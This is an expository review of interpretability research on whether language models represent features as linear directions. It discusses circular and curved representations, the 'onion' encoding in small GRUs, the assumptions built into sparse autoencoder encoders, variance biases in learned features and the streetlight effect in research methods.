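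The model still uses circles to compute the sum, but their periods are those of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced much of this computation to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

These results are compatible with the weekday interventions, which changed the activation at the day's own token. A model might identify the day from its position on the circle, then convert it to a number and do the addition elsewhere, so changing that position would still change the answer. The models could also use different methods, since Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rather than Llama 3.1 8B.

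### A curve that counts characters

Text with a fixed line width needs a line break whenever the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks, even though it receives tokens rather than an image of the page. They found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line and represents the total number of characters as a position on a curve in a few dimensions.

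A character count would fit on a straight line, but storing it along a curve lets a single neuron respond only to counts near a given value. On a line, every linear reading rises or falls steadily with the count, so a neuron that applies a threshold to it can respond to counts above 40 but can't single out counts near 40. Let z be the count as a fraction of 80 characters, and suppose the model stores the two numbers (z, z²). The linear reading z − z² peaks at z = 0.5, or 40 characters, so one neuron can respond to a narrow range around 40.

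*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes the general argument. If a curve's coordinates are a constant, z, z² and so on up to zᵖ, a linear map can read any polynomial in z up to degree p. A curve that bends into more dimensions therefore lets later layers compute more functions of the count in a single linear step.

Gurnee and colleagues found families of features in which each feature responds to part of the curve. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies sparse autoencoders to open-weight models and also finds features whose responses rise to a peak and then fall as the position in the line changes.

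Curves can also help a model compare two quantities. Attention heads score pairs of positions with a dot product. If the current count lies at angle s on a circle and the line width at angle t, their dot product is cos(t − s), which depends only on the difference between them, and therefore on the space left. On a straight line, the dot product would be s × t, which doesn't give the difference. If a head first rotates one of the two quantities around the circle, the score peaks at a different amount of remaining space. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that "twist" the count curves, although the curves in Claude are more complicated than circles.

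*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* provides causal evidence that such a curve matters. In a small transformer trained on the same kind of task, the curve appeared at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the subspace that contained the count had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

### Position stored as size

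In the cases so far, models use several directions for one feature. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that reuse the same direction for different features and distinguish them by size. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep updating a single activation. They had to memorise up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order.

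To see how size can encode position, suppose there are two symbols, written as 1 and −1, and three positions. The network could store the whole sequence in one number:

h = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃.

The sequence (1, −1, 1) gives 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Because 3 is positive, the first symbol must be 1. Subtracting its contribution of 4 leaves −1, which is negative, so the second symbol is −1. Subtracting its contribution of −2 leaves 1, which is the third symbol. Csordás and colleagues compare this process to peeling an onion.

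The second symbol is 1 when h is 7, 5, −1 or −3, and −1 when h is 3, 1, −5 or −7. These two groups alternate along the line, so no threshold on h can recover the symbol. In a real GRU, a token's contribution identifies the symbol by its direction and the position by its size.

The researchers didn't start with this idea. They first searched for a separate linear subspace for each position, and then for one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Neither existed, as far as they could tell, in the smallest networks. They then noticed that the gates that control how much of each new token enters the activation closed gradually as the sequence went on. This led them to try replacing symbol A with symbol B at position j by adding

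s_j(e_B − e_A),

where e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the symbols and s_j is a size that depends on the position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention made the network produce the intended sequence.

| Assumption behind the intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
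| A size for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so the onion explains most but not all of what they do. Csordás and colleagues tested whether the search for subspaces had failed simply because the method doesn't work on small networks. They applied it to equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous outputs as input, and it succeeded.

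The evidence for a nonlinear representation comes from the small networks, where the size-based intervention worked and both linear alternatives failed. The intervention's success alone doesn't show that a representation is nonlinear, because it also worked on the large networks, which had linear subspaces for each position.

### When distance on a curve means something

Modell and colleagues try to explain when the shape of a curve reflects the concept it represents. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the values form a loop, and the distance is the number of days between two dates by the shorter way round. As in Elhage and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, an activation is a sum with one term per feature, but here a term's unit vector can depend on the feature's value.

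Their first assumption is that values and vectors correspond one to one and continuously, so a loop of values gives a loop of vectors and an interval gives an unbroken curve, however much either one bends. Their second assumption is that when two values are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on d and falls as d grows. This similarity is then well approximated by 1 − cd² for some positive constant c. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so here it is about 2cd², and the vectors are about √(2c)·d apart. Distance along the curve is the sum of many such small steps, so it is proportional to the distance between the values.

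Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Their spacing matched the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are more than four times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. The fit is striking, but the researchers chose this scale after equal spacing had failed to match the data. Dates in a separate OpenAI model that converts texts into vectors gave a correlation of 0.97 with the yearly loop. The evidence for colours was weaker.

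The theory gives a reason why curves would be useful if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't prove that training produces them. Gupta and colleagues cite other work from 2026 that traces circular arrangements to correlations in the training data. Such correlations would explain how GPT-2 could arrange the days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

### Which counterexamples remain

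Lee and colleagues count circles, spirals and onions as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues call their weekday circle nonlinear only in the sense that it needs more than one dimension. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat the usual hypothesis as a special case in which every manifold is a ray. They found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, but acknowledge that the word "manifold" is "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

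How well a linear probe reads a circular feature depends on the labels. If the weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 0 to 6, can explain at most 66% of the variation. If it predicts the sine and cosine of the day's angle instead, it can be perfect. This moves the nonlinear step from the probe into the labels, and a researcher has to suspect a circle before choosing those labels. The Othello researchers also changed their labels, but the new ones followed from the rules of the game.

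The table compares the cases under two readings of the hypothesis. The first is that each feature has a single direction. The second, Olah's, is that features add together and grow stronger without changing direction.

| Case | One direction per feature | Features add and scale | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | Counterexample, unless each day is a separate feature | Compatible | Grouping sparse autoencoder directions |
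| Number helix | Counterexample | Compatible | Principal components and Fourier analysis |
| Character-count curve | Counterexample | Compatible | Sparse features that each cover part of the curve |
| Onion in small GRUs | Counterexample | Counterexample | Inspecting gates after linear searches failed |

Only the onion representation contradicts both readings. Its contributions add up, but a larger contribution means the same symbol at a different position, not more of the same feature. This shows that training can produce a representation that is nonlinear in the deeper sense, though only in small networks on an artificial task. The larger GRUs, which had more room, learned linear subspaces.

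Lee and colleagues list one more candidate from 2025, in which an input has a feature more strongly the closer its activation is to a central point. Walker and colleagues reported such features in the last layers of an image model and of GPT-2 Large. A linear reading doesn't in general measure closeness to a point, because it keeps rising past that point. But if all the activations have about the same length, the ones closest to the point also have the highest readings along its direction, so a linear probe would do just as well.

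## Experiments in which the method determined what was found

Csordás and colleagues could tell they had missed something when their searches for linear subspaces failed, because the networks had clearly stored the tokens. But nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so a method can miss one without anyone noticing. Several groups have therefore tested methods on features they chose themselves, either by training a network to compute them or by generating artificial activations.

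### Two features learned equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small multi-layer perceptron on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to report an easy feature of each list, the value of a single entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The remaining 27 entries were noise. By the end of training, the network got both features right on new lists.

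The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, where a linear classifier reads each feature. They used a regression that runs in the opposite direction to a probe, predicting the activation a from the feature's value f. With the average activation subtracted, the share of variance that the feature explains is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖a − W·f‖²) / (average of ‖a‖²),

where W is the best-fitting set of weights. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a later paper addressed to neuroscientists. Yet both features did the same job, which was to determine one output through one linear step.

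The network represents the hard feature linearly. Its own linear classifier reads the feature without errors, so a linear probe could too. The feature is nonlinear only as a function of the input. A researcher who already suspected that the network was tracking odd sums would find a direction for them with an ordinary probe, but the low variance is a problem for researchers who don't yet know what to look for.

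### Where the gap comes from

One cause is the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and a linear readout could recover that feature with at least 98% accuracy even before training. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature alone and added the easy one later, the gap in variance explained narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

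The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't equivalent. Take the clash of tones between an email and its reply, the XOR example from earlier. A network can detect it with either of these pairs of intermediate units:

| Email and reply | Clash? | "At least one is formal", "both are formal" | "Only the email is formal", "only the reply is formal" |
|---|---|---|---|
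| Formal, formal | No | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Formal, casual | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Casual, formal | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Casual, casual | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Subtracting the two numbers in the third column detects a clash, and so does adding the two in the fourth. The third column gives both kinds of clash the same code, while the fourth gives both kinds of match the same code. Each encoding therefore discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can convert either into the other. A network that mixes such encodings computes the hard feature across many directions, and little of the resulting variance tracks the feature's final value. The natural encodings of a linear feature, by contrast, are all linear transformations of one another.

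To measure this effect, Lampinen and colleagues predicted activations from all 16 combinations of the four relevant entries instead of only "odd" or "even", which captures the variance from any function of those entries. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases slightly reversed in favor of the hard feature. The two causes together therefore account for most of the difference. But this measurement requires knowing which parts of the input matter, and researchers seldom know that for a language model.

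### What unlabelled methods miss

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance. In this network, the top two components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. Someone who saw only that plot might conclude that the network did something very simple. Examining single units wouldn't have helped much, because most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one.

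Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brains with models, has the same weakness. It measures whether two systems place the same pairs of inputs close together. Suppose a network's activation is (3x, y), where x is 1 or −1 for the easy feature and y is 1 or −1 for the hard one. The first number has nine times the variance of the second, so two inputs that differ only in x are a squared distance of 36 apart, while two that differ only in y are 4 apart. Over random pairs of inputs, these squared distances correlate at 0.99 with those in a network that encodes only x and at 0.11 with those in a network that encodes only y, so the analysis would barely register y, even though it is half of what the network computes.

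Lampinen and colleagues describe a trained network that computed both an easy and a hard feature. It looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like others trained on exactly the same hard features. This also affects how neuroscientists judge models, because they often treat how accurately one person's brain activity predicts another's as a ceiling and regard the rest as noise. Some of that "noise" could be features that two brains encode in incompatible ways.

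Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because it would mostly amplify irrelevant variation. The network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer have no effect on them. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use tools such as regression, clustering or principal components to choose what to intervene on.

"Bias" may not be the right word, since the difference in variance is real and changes how large a disturbance it takes to alter the output. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, but they object to inferring that a signal with more variance matters more to the computation.

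### Computing on encrypted numbers

For an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues turn to homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version uses a secret number, say 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose whole numbers q and r at random, keeping r small, and compute

c = 101q + 2r + m.

A ciphertext c decrypts to 1 if dividing it by 101 leaves an odd remainder, and to 0 if the remainder is even. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 714. With q = 12 and r = 2, the bit 0 becomes 1,216. Their sum is 1,930, which leaves an odd remainder, 11, and so decrypts to 1, the correct answer to "is exactly one of the bits 1?" Their product is 868,224, which leaves an even remainder, 28, and so decrypts to 0, the correct answer to "are both bits 1?" These two operations are enough to build any logical circuit. Real schemes need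 far larger numbers and extra steps to stop the remainders from growing too large.

You cannot tell that 714 stands for 1 from its size or from the fact that it is even. A linear probe on such numbers would find nothing, although the computer uses the bits correctly at every step. The example shows that a system can compute with information without representing it readably, but it gives no reason to think that training produces anything similar. People designed these schemes to be unreadable, and the schemes are too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

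### The region in which a hidden unit responds

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, and researchers often use them in the hope of listing all of a model's features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder, which converts an activation into hidden units, limits in advance which features those units can isolate.

Each hidden unit i in a standard sparse autoencoder starts by computing a linear score from the activation,

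v_i = w_i·a + b_i.

A nonlinear function then decides which units stay active. The set of activations for which a unit is active is its receptive field, a term from neuroscience. Its shape follows directly from the nonlinear function:

- **ReLU** sets negative scores to zero, so the unit is active when w_i·a + b_i > 0. This is the rule for a linear probe, and it selects everything on one side of a hyperplane.
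- **JumpReLU** sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold θ_i. This moves the hyperplane without bending it.
- **TopK** keeps only the K largest scores. If the scores have no constants b_i, doubling the activation doubles every score and leaves their ranking unchanged. A unit's response region therefore consists of pyramids that extend outwards from the origin, and whether the unit is active depends on the activation's angle but not its length.

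A unit can respond to every example of a concept and to nothing else only if the concept's activations fit the unit's region. TopK also allows the same number of active units for every concept, although a concept that varies along 60 directions generally needs more units to describe it than one that varies along six.

Training adjusts the weights but can't change these shapes. Hindupur and colleagues express this as one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem is to find a dictionary that reconstructs activations well from few units, using only the codes that the encoder's inner problem produces. Those may not be the best sparse codes.

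They designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each hidden unit has a prototype, a point p_i in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each prototype and applies the sparsemax function to −λ‖a − p_i‖², where λ controls how strongly distance affects the result. Sparsemax returns nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and it sets the most distant units to exactly zero. With λ = 1, three units at squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3 get values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active units can vary between activations.

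| Encoder | Where a unit responds | Assumption about concepts | Can use more units for concepts with more dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a hyperplane | A hyperplane separates each from the rest | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a hyperplane | A hyperplane separates each from the rest | Yes |
| TopK | Pyramids with their tips at one point | They differ in angle and have equal dimensions | No |
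| SpaDE | A region around a prototype | Distance separates them | Yes |

### Six clusters in a plane

To test the predictions, Hindupur and colleagues generated six clusters of points in two dimensions, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin and alternating between distances of 1 and 3 from it. They treated each cluster as a concept. They scored hidden units with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of points activating the unit that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the unit).

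The three outer clusters form a triangle with the inner clusters inside it. No straight line can separate a point inside a triangle from all three corners, so a ReLU unit that responds to an inner cluster must also respond to at least one outer cluster. Because the clusters are the same size, that unit's precision for the inner cluster is at most about one half and its F1 at most about 0.67. The trained ReLU and JumpReLU units reached 1 for an outer cluster and no more than 0.5 for an inner one, while SpaDE reached 1 for both.

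Each inner cluster has its own direction, 60 degrees from those of its neighbours. The failure therefore shows that a concept can correspond to a direction even when no threshold on a linear score isolates it. Hindupur and colleagues see this as a challenge to the usual argument that the linear representation hypothesis justifies ReLU autoencoders.

TopK should have been able to isolate the inner clusters, because they differ in angle, but it scored rather poorly on both kinds of cluster. With less sparse settings, it had learned to use two units as ordinary coordinate axes, which reconstruct every point in the plane without identifying any cluster. All four types of sparse autoencoder reached similar reconstruction errors, so this usual check would not have shown which one had found the concepts.

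Another test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, each varying along a different number of directions, from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the number of directions along which that cluster varied. The other encoders adjusted how many units they used.

The remaining tests used trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best units identified parts of speech perfectly, and the ReLU and JumpReLU units scored lower. This comparison favoured SpaDE's competitors, since the researchers tuned the competitors' sparsity on this data but reused SpaDE's settings from the artificial clusters. In DINOv2, an image model, they used 200 hidden units to look for ten classes of picture. SpaDE had the best units for every class, and some, such as those for French horns and petrol pumps, were perfect.

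Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE for the two properties they then tested, and they don't claim that it is the best choice in general. They studied only concepts that exclude one another, as parts of speech do, but most texts involve many concepts at once.

### When concepts add up

Bhalla and colleagues later trained SpaDE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It explained about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% to 96% for five types of direction-based autoencoder, so they left it out of their main analysis.

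They also prove that prototypes are unsuitable for separating concepts that occur together. Suppose a model's activation for "a Monday in January" is a vector for Monday plus a vector for January. A prototype near this activation represents the combination. Covering every combination of day and month takes 84 prototypes, while a dictionary of directions needs at most 19, and each further concept multiplies the number of prototypes. If the day and month vectors lie in perpendicular subspaces, no accurate prototype can lie on the weekday circle, because the month's contribution always moves it off the circle.

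Averaging prototypes doesn't help. The average of "Monday in January" and "Thursday in June" has a weekday part of (0.05, 0.22), halfway between Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). That point is close to the centre of the circle and far from every day. Dictionaries of directions avoid this because they can add a day and a month independently. SpaDE's advantage in the earlier tests therefore depended on the concepts being mutually exclusive, just as ReLU's success depends on concepts that a hyperplane can separate. Bhalla and colleagues think separate groups of prototypes for separate concepts might work, but they didn't test this.

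### A curve in pieces

Bhalla and colleagues were mainly interested in what direction-based autoencoders do with a manifold. The weekday circle illustrates the three possibilities they distinguish:

- **Capture:** the autoencoder uses two directions that span the circle's plane. With a suitable constant, both units can be active for nearly every day, and their two values together give the position. Neither unit means anything by itself.
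- **Shattering:** each unit responds to one part of the circle, for instance one unit per day.
- **Dilution:** many units respond to overlapping parts, with several active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an autoencoder captures a manifold if its dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's subspace, it reconstructs the manifold well, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, where k = 2, the limit is 1/3. But the proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing units, which a trained encoder only approximates.

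They first tested TopK autoencoders on artificial data. Each of the two million training points was the sum of points from four manifolds, drawn from a set of 48 circles, spheres, helices and other shapes. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when K, the number of active units, was close to four. They split manifolds among unrelated groups of units when K was lower and diluted them when it was higher.

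They then trained the five direction-based types of autoencoder on Llama activations from 500 million tokens, in most cases allowing roughly 64 to 256 active units per token. To test whether an autoencoder had captured a manifold, they selected the directions that best explained it, one at a time, and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed it from those alone. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold needed, so the autoencoders had diluted the manifolds. To represent years, most of them learned some units that responded to the last digit and others that responded to particular decades. A researcher who looked at these units individually would see unrelated detectors and no sign of a curve.

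Different types of autoencoder divided the weekday circle into regions of different shapes, which matched the assumptions that Hindupur and colleagues had derived. Individual directions matched poorly between autoencoders, but when Bhalla and colleagues compared only how the autoencoders encoded points on a given manifold, the results agreed closely. This could explain some reports that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, since they may divide the same curve differently.

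Finding the pieces that belong together requires another method, with its own assumptions. Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to think that grouping directions by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss some manifolds. The directions that span a plane may be perpendicular, and those for distant parts of a curve needn't be similar either. They grouped units by when they were active instead, using a model from physics:

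P(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i).

Here s_i is 1 if unit i is active and −1 if it isn't, h_i accounts for how often the unit is active overall, and J_ij measures the direct connection between units i and j. Two units tend to be active together when J_ij is strongly positive, as in capture, and to exclude each other when it is strongly negative, as in shattering. Either pattern is evidence that the two units belong to one manifold.

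In a test on colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The comparison used only three units for each of the three manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because diluted units give a confusing mixture of positive and negative connections.

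Showing that an autoencoder has broken up a manifold also requires knowing that the manifold was there. If the weekday circle is seven separate rays, as Gupta and colleagues argue, one unit per day is the correct description and a smooth circle is the artefact. Years or temperatures are better candidates for continuous features. Bhalla and colleagues found that steering between neighbouring values changed Llama's outputs smoothly, but Gupta and colleagues found that such smoothness can depend on the layer.

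### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Sparse autoencoders can be tested on a practical task without settling which features are real. If an autoencoder's hidden units correspond to a model's own features, classification should be easier with a probe that uses those units as inputs than with a plain probe, which has to find a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes on many classification tasks. Bhalla and colleagues cite the result as evidence that sparse autoencoders have limited use for probing.

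The hidden units could fail to help even if the autoencoder reconstructed activations almost perfectly. The reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of each unit's value z_i times its direction d_i. A plain probe w applied to it gives

w·(Σ z_i d_i) = Σ z_i (w·d_i),

apart from a constant. A linear probe on all the hidden units can therefore do anything that a plain probe could do with the reconstruction. It can't recover what the reconstruction leaves out. In the network that learned odd sums, the hard feature explained about 5% of the variance. An autoencoder that explains 86% of the variance could lose such a feature entirely. Restricting the probe to a few units adds another risk, because a diluted feature needs many.

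A plain probe's success doesn't show that the model's features are linear, because such comparisons cover only concepts that somebody thought to label. Autoencoders are still useful because, unlike probes, they can lead researchers to concepts nobody had thought to label, such as measurement error in scientific text.

### From small networks to large models

Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns of variance in transformers and image networks, and with different training algorithms. Features that were more common in the data, or that a transformer had to output earlier, also tended to explain more variance. Some combinations of task, architecture and training algorithm weakened or reversed the pattern. Lampinen and colleagues cite similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data, but the ratio of 50% to 5% comes from one small network. To calculate such a ratio for a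 language model, researchers would need to know which features the model uses and show that they play equal roles.

The shapes of the response regions follow from the encoder's formula, so a ReLU unit responds on one side of a hyperplane in a model of any size. But how often this causes problems may differ in larger models. Six clusters in a plane can be hard to separate with straight lines, whereas six clusters in thousands of dimensions would almost always be linearly separable, as Cover's result on labellings suggests. Language models may have far more features than dimensions, which would make separation harder. The lower ReLU scores in the grammar and image models suggest that the problem isn't confined to two dimensions, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't test a large language model.

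Bhalla and colleagues knew that each point in their artificial data combined four manifolds, and capture worked best with about four active units. Nobody knows how many manifolds a typical Llama activation combines, so the dilution they found in Llama could come from the method itself or from settings far from the best ones. They also chose most of their test concepts in advance and varied each one in sentences written for the purpose, such as "They are 40 years old". The same concepts may be harder to recognise in ordinary text, where many things vary at once.

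## The argument that linear tools shape the questions researchers ask

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check a method against, so what researchers find depends on what they decide to look for and how. The worry is that researchers used to working with directions may, out of habit, choose questions they can answer by finding a direction, then treat the answers as evidence that networks represent features as directions.

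### Hammers and streetlights

In 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan named the general problem the law of the instrument, which says that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. Kaplan had scientists in mind, who tend to formulate problems in ways that require the techniques they are already good at. Two years later, the psychologist Abraham Maslow published the better-known version, in which everything looks like a nail.

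Kaplan also wrote about a joke in which a drunk man loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where looking is easiest rather than where the thing is likely to be.

Starting under the light can still be sensible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the streetlight and an 80% chance that they are in the dark park. If the keys are under the light, a search there finds them 90% of the time. If they are in the park, a search there finds them only 10% of the time. The first search therefore has an 18% chance of success under the light, compared with 8% in the park. If the man looks under the light and finds nothing, the probability that the keys are there falls to about 2%. A second search there would succeed about 2% of the time, compared with about 10% for the park. His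 mistake is to keep looking under the light after the first search fails.

### When a tool becomes a theory

In *From Tools to Theories*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) described a stronger effect, in which scientists turn a tool into a theory of what they study. He argued that scientists draw new theoretical concepts from tools once they use them routinely, and that a community accepts those concepts more readily if its members know the tools.

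One of his examples is the detection of faint sounds. From 1834, psychologists held that people hear a tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. By 1955, more than 80% of experimental articles in leading psychology journals used statistical tests. Around that time, Tanner and others proposed that the mind works like a statistician testing a hypothesis. It compares how probable its sensory input would be with and without a tone, and reports a tone if the ratio passes a criterion that depends on how serious each kind of error would be. This theory led to new questions, such as how to shift a person's criterion, and to new data, because experimenters began to record false alarms as well as misses. Tanner and Swets admitted that the theory seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data.

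In the other example, a tool also changed what experimenters showed people. In the 1940s, Albert Michotte studied causation by showing people moving dots and finding out when one seemed to push another. In 1967, Harold Kelley proposed that people infer causes through something like an analysis of variance, a statistical method that about 70% of experimental articles already used. The method needs repeated observations, so later experimenters told people how often events had occurred, information that had played no part in Michotte's work.

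Researchers who borrow a tool's mathematics can also adopt the habits of its users. Nineteenth-century astronomers trusted their theories and used significance tests to discard bad observations, whereas psychologists trusted their data and used similar tests to reject theories. Kelley imagined a mind that used the tests as psychologists did. A comparable habit in interpretability would be to treat a failed linear probe as a sign that the model doesn't represent the feature.

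Gigerenzer supports his account with two earlier cases. In 1927, Thurstone published a model mathematically equivalent to the later theory of detection, but neither he nor his followers interpreted it as describing a mind that does statistics. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik described the mind as an intuitive statistician that used correlations, but correlations were the tool of a rival school, and experimental psychologists rejected the idea. Both cases fit Gigerenzer's account, but he knew of only one case of each kind.

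Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, warn of a circle in which scientists favour theories that match their tools and then support those theories with data that only the same tools can produce. They don't conclude that such theories are false. A metaphor based on a tool can open up new research as well as hide things, and they leave open whether a particular metaphor leads to good science.

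The parallel with linear probes is close. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, later layers read features much as a probe does, so researchers who accept it are attributing their own method to the network. But they also have an independent reason to take the hypothesis seriously, because transformer layers begin by multiplying activations by matrices, which anyone with the weights can check. Psychologists in the 1960s had no comparable way to check whether the mind performs an analysis of variance.

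### The argument in four premises

Applied to interpretability, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers usually try linear methods first.
2. Linear methods detect linearly represented features better than other features.
3. When a linear search fails, researchers seldom follow it with a nonlinear one.
4. Researchers cite the features they find as a reason to keep using linear methods.

If all four premises are true, the known features will make the network look more linear than it is, and this impression will encourage researchers to search more with linear tools.

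A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, half of them linear, and linear methods detect 90% of the linear features and 10% of the others. Researchers would then find 450 linear features and 50 nonlinear ones, so 90% of the features they found would be linear. With the same detection rates, that share would be 69% if only 20% of the network's features were linear, and 97% if 80% were. In each case, the ratio of linear to nonlinear features found is nine times the true ratio. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the detection rates, but nobody knows them for a language model.

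The 90% figure also depends on researchers recognising that 50 of the 500 features are nonlinear. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property always returns a direction, so a researcher who checked nothing else would record all 500 as linear.

The distortion depends heavily on what researchers do after a failed search. If they followed up the 450 missed nonlinear features with a method that found 60% of them, they would find 270 more features, and the linear share of all features found would fall from 90% to 58%.

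### How common linear tools are

Lee and colleagues counted new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The rise shows that the idea has become familiar, but not that more researchers believe it, because the count includes papers by critics. The count also isn't adjusted for growth in the field.

Their classification of 67 individual papers is more informative, though some papers fall into more than one group. Thirty-eight use the hypothesis as an assumption to justify a linear method. Eleven offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, and one investigates when the hypothesis holds. The 67 are about a ninth of the papers that use the phrase, so the proportions may not be typical.

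A paper can also assume the hypothesis and still be critical. The 38 include papers in which Tan and colleagues found steering unreliable, Makelov and colleagues examined misleading swaps, and Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to a network.

So linear methods are common, and many papers adopt them without testing the assumption behind them. The figures don't show which methods researchers try first. Researchers may well start with linear ones, which take little compute and are less likely to learn the task themselves. The streetlight calculation shows that starting with the easiest search can be the right choice.

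### Missed features and misdescribed ones

The second premise is clearly true of some features, such as language in the earlier example, where French and English texts differed only in their distance from zero. But linear probes easily detect many features that need more than one direction. If the weekday circle is a single feature, a researcher who uses a separate probe for each day has detected the feature but described it wrongly.

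A tool can also miss a feature that is represented linearly, as happened with the odd-sum feature in the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained.

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue more broadly that analysing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to reveal features of the activations instead of features of the model. They use "features of the activations" to mean whatever helps to describe the activations' statistical patterns, and "features of the model" to mean the quantities the model uses in its computations. The two can differ because activations inherit patterns from the data. If every input lies on a complicated curve, the activations will too, even if the model never uses that fact.

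In one of their examples, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the one combination of them that gives the answer. A smaller version has two neurons that compute the size of x without its sign. The first outputs max(0, x) and the second max(0, −x), and the next layer adds them to get |x|:

| Input x | Activation | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
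| 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| −0.3 | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| −0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |

A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, because it can then describe each activation with a single active unit. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the top principal component is the difference between the two neurons, which equals x, and it explains 80% of the variance. Both methods describe the activations accurately, and both emphasize the sign of x, which the model discards.

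Nonlinear tools would have the same problem, since a method for finding curves could also find one that the model doesn't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information about the rest of the model, such as activations or gradients from several layers, or the weights. They acknowledge that weights are harder to study because there are far more of them, so researchers' preference for activations may itself be partly a streetlight effect. Researchers can also connect activations to the texts that produced them, which is an advantage besides convenience. The examples show how the problem arises, but not how often it affects the features that researchers report.

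### After a failed search

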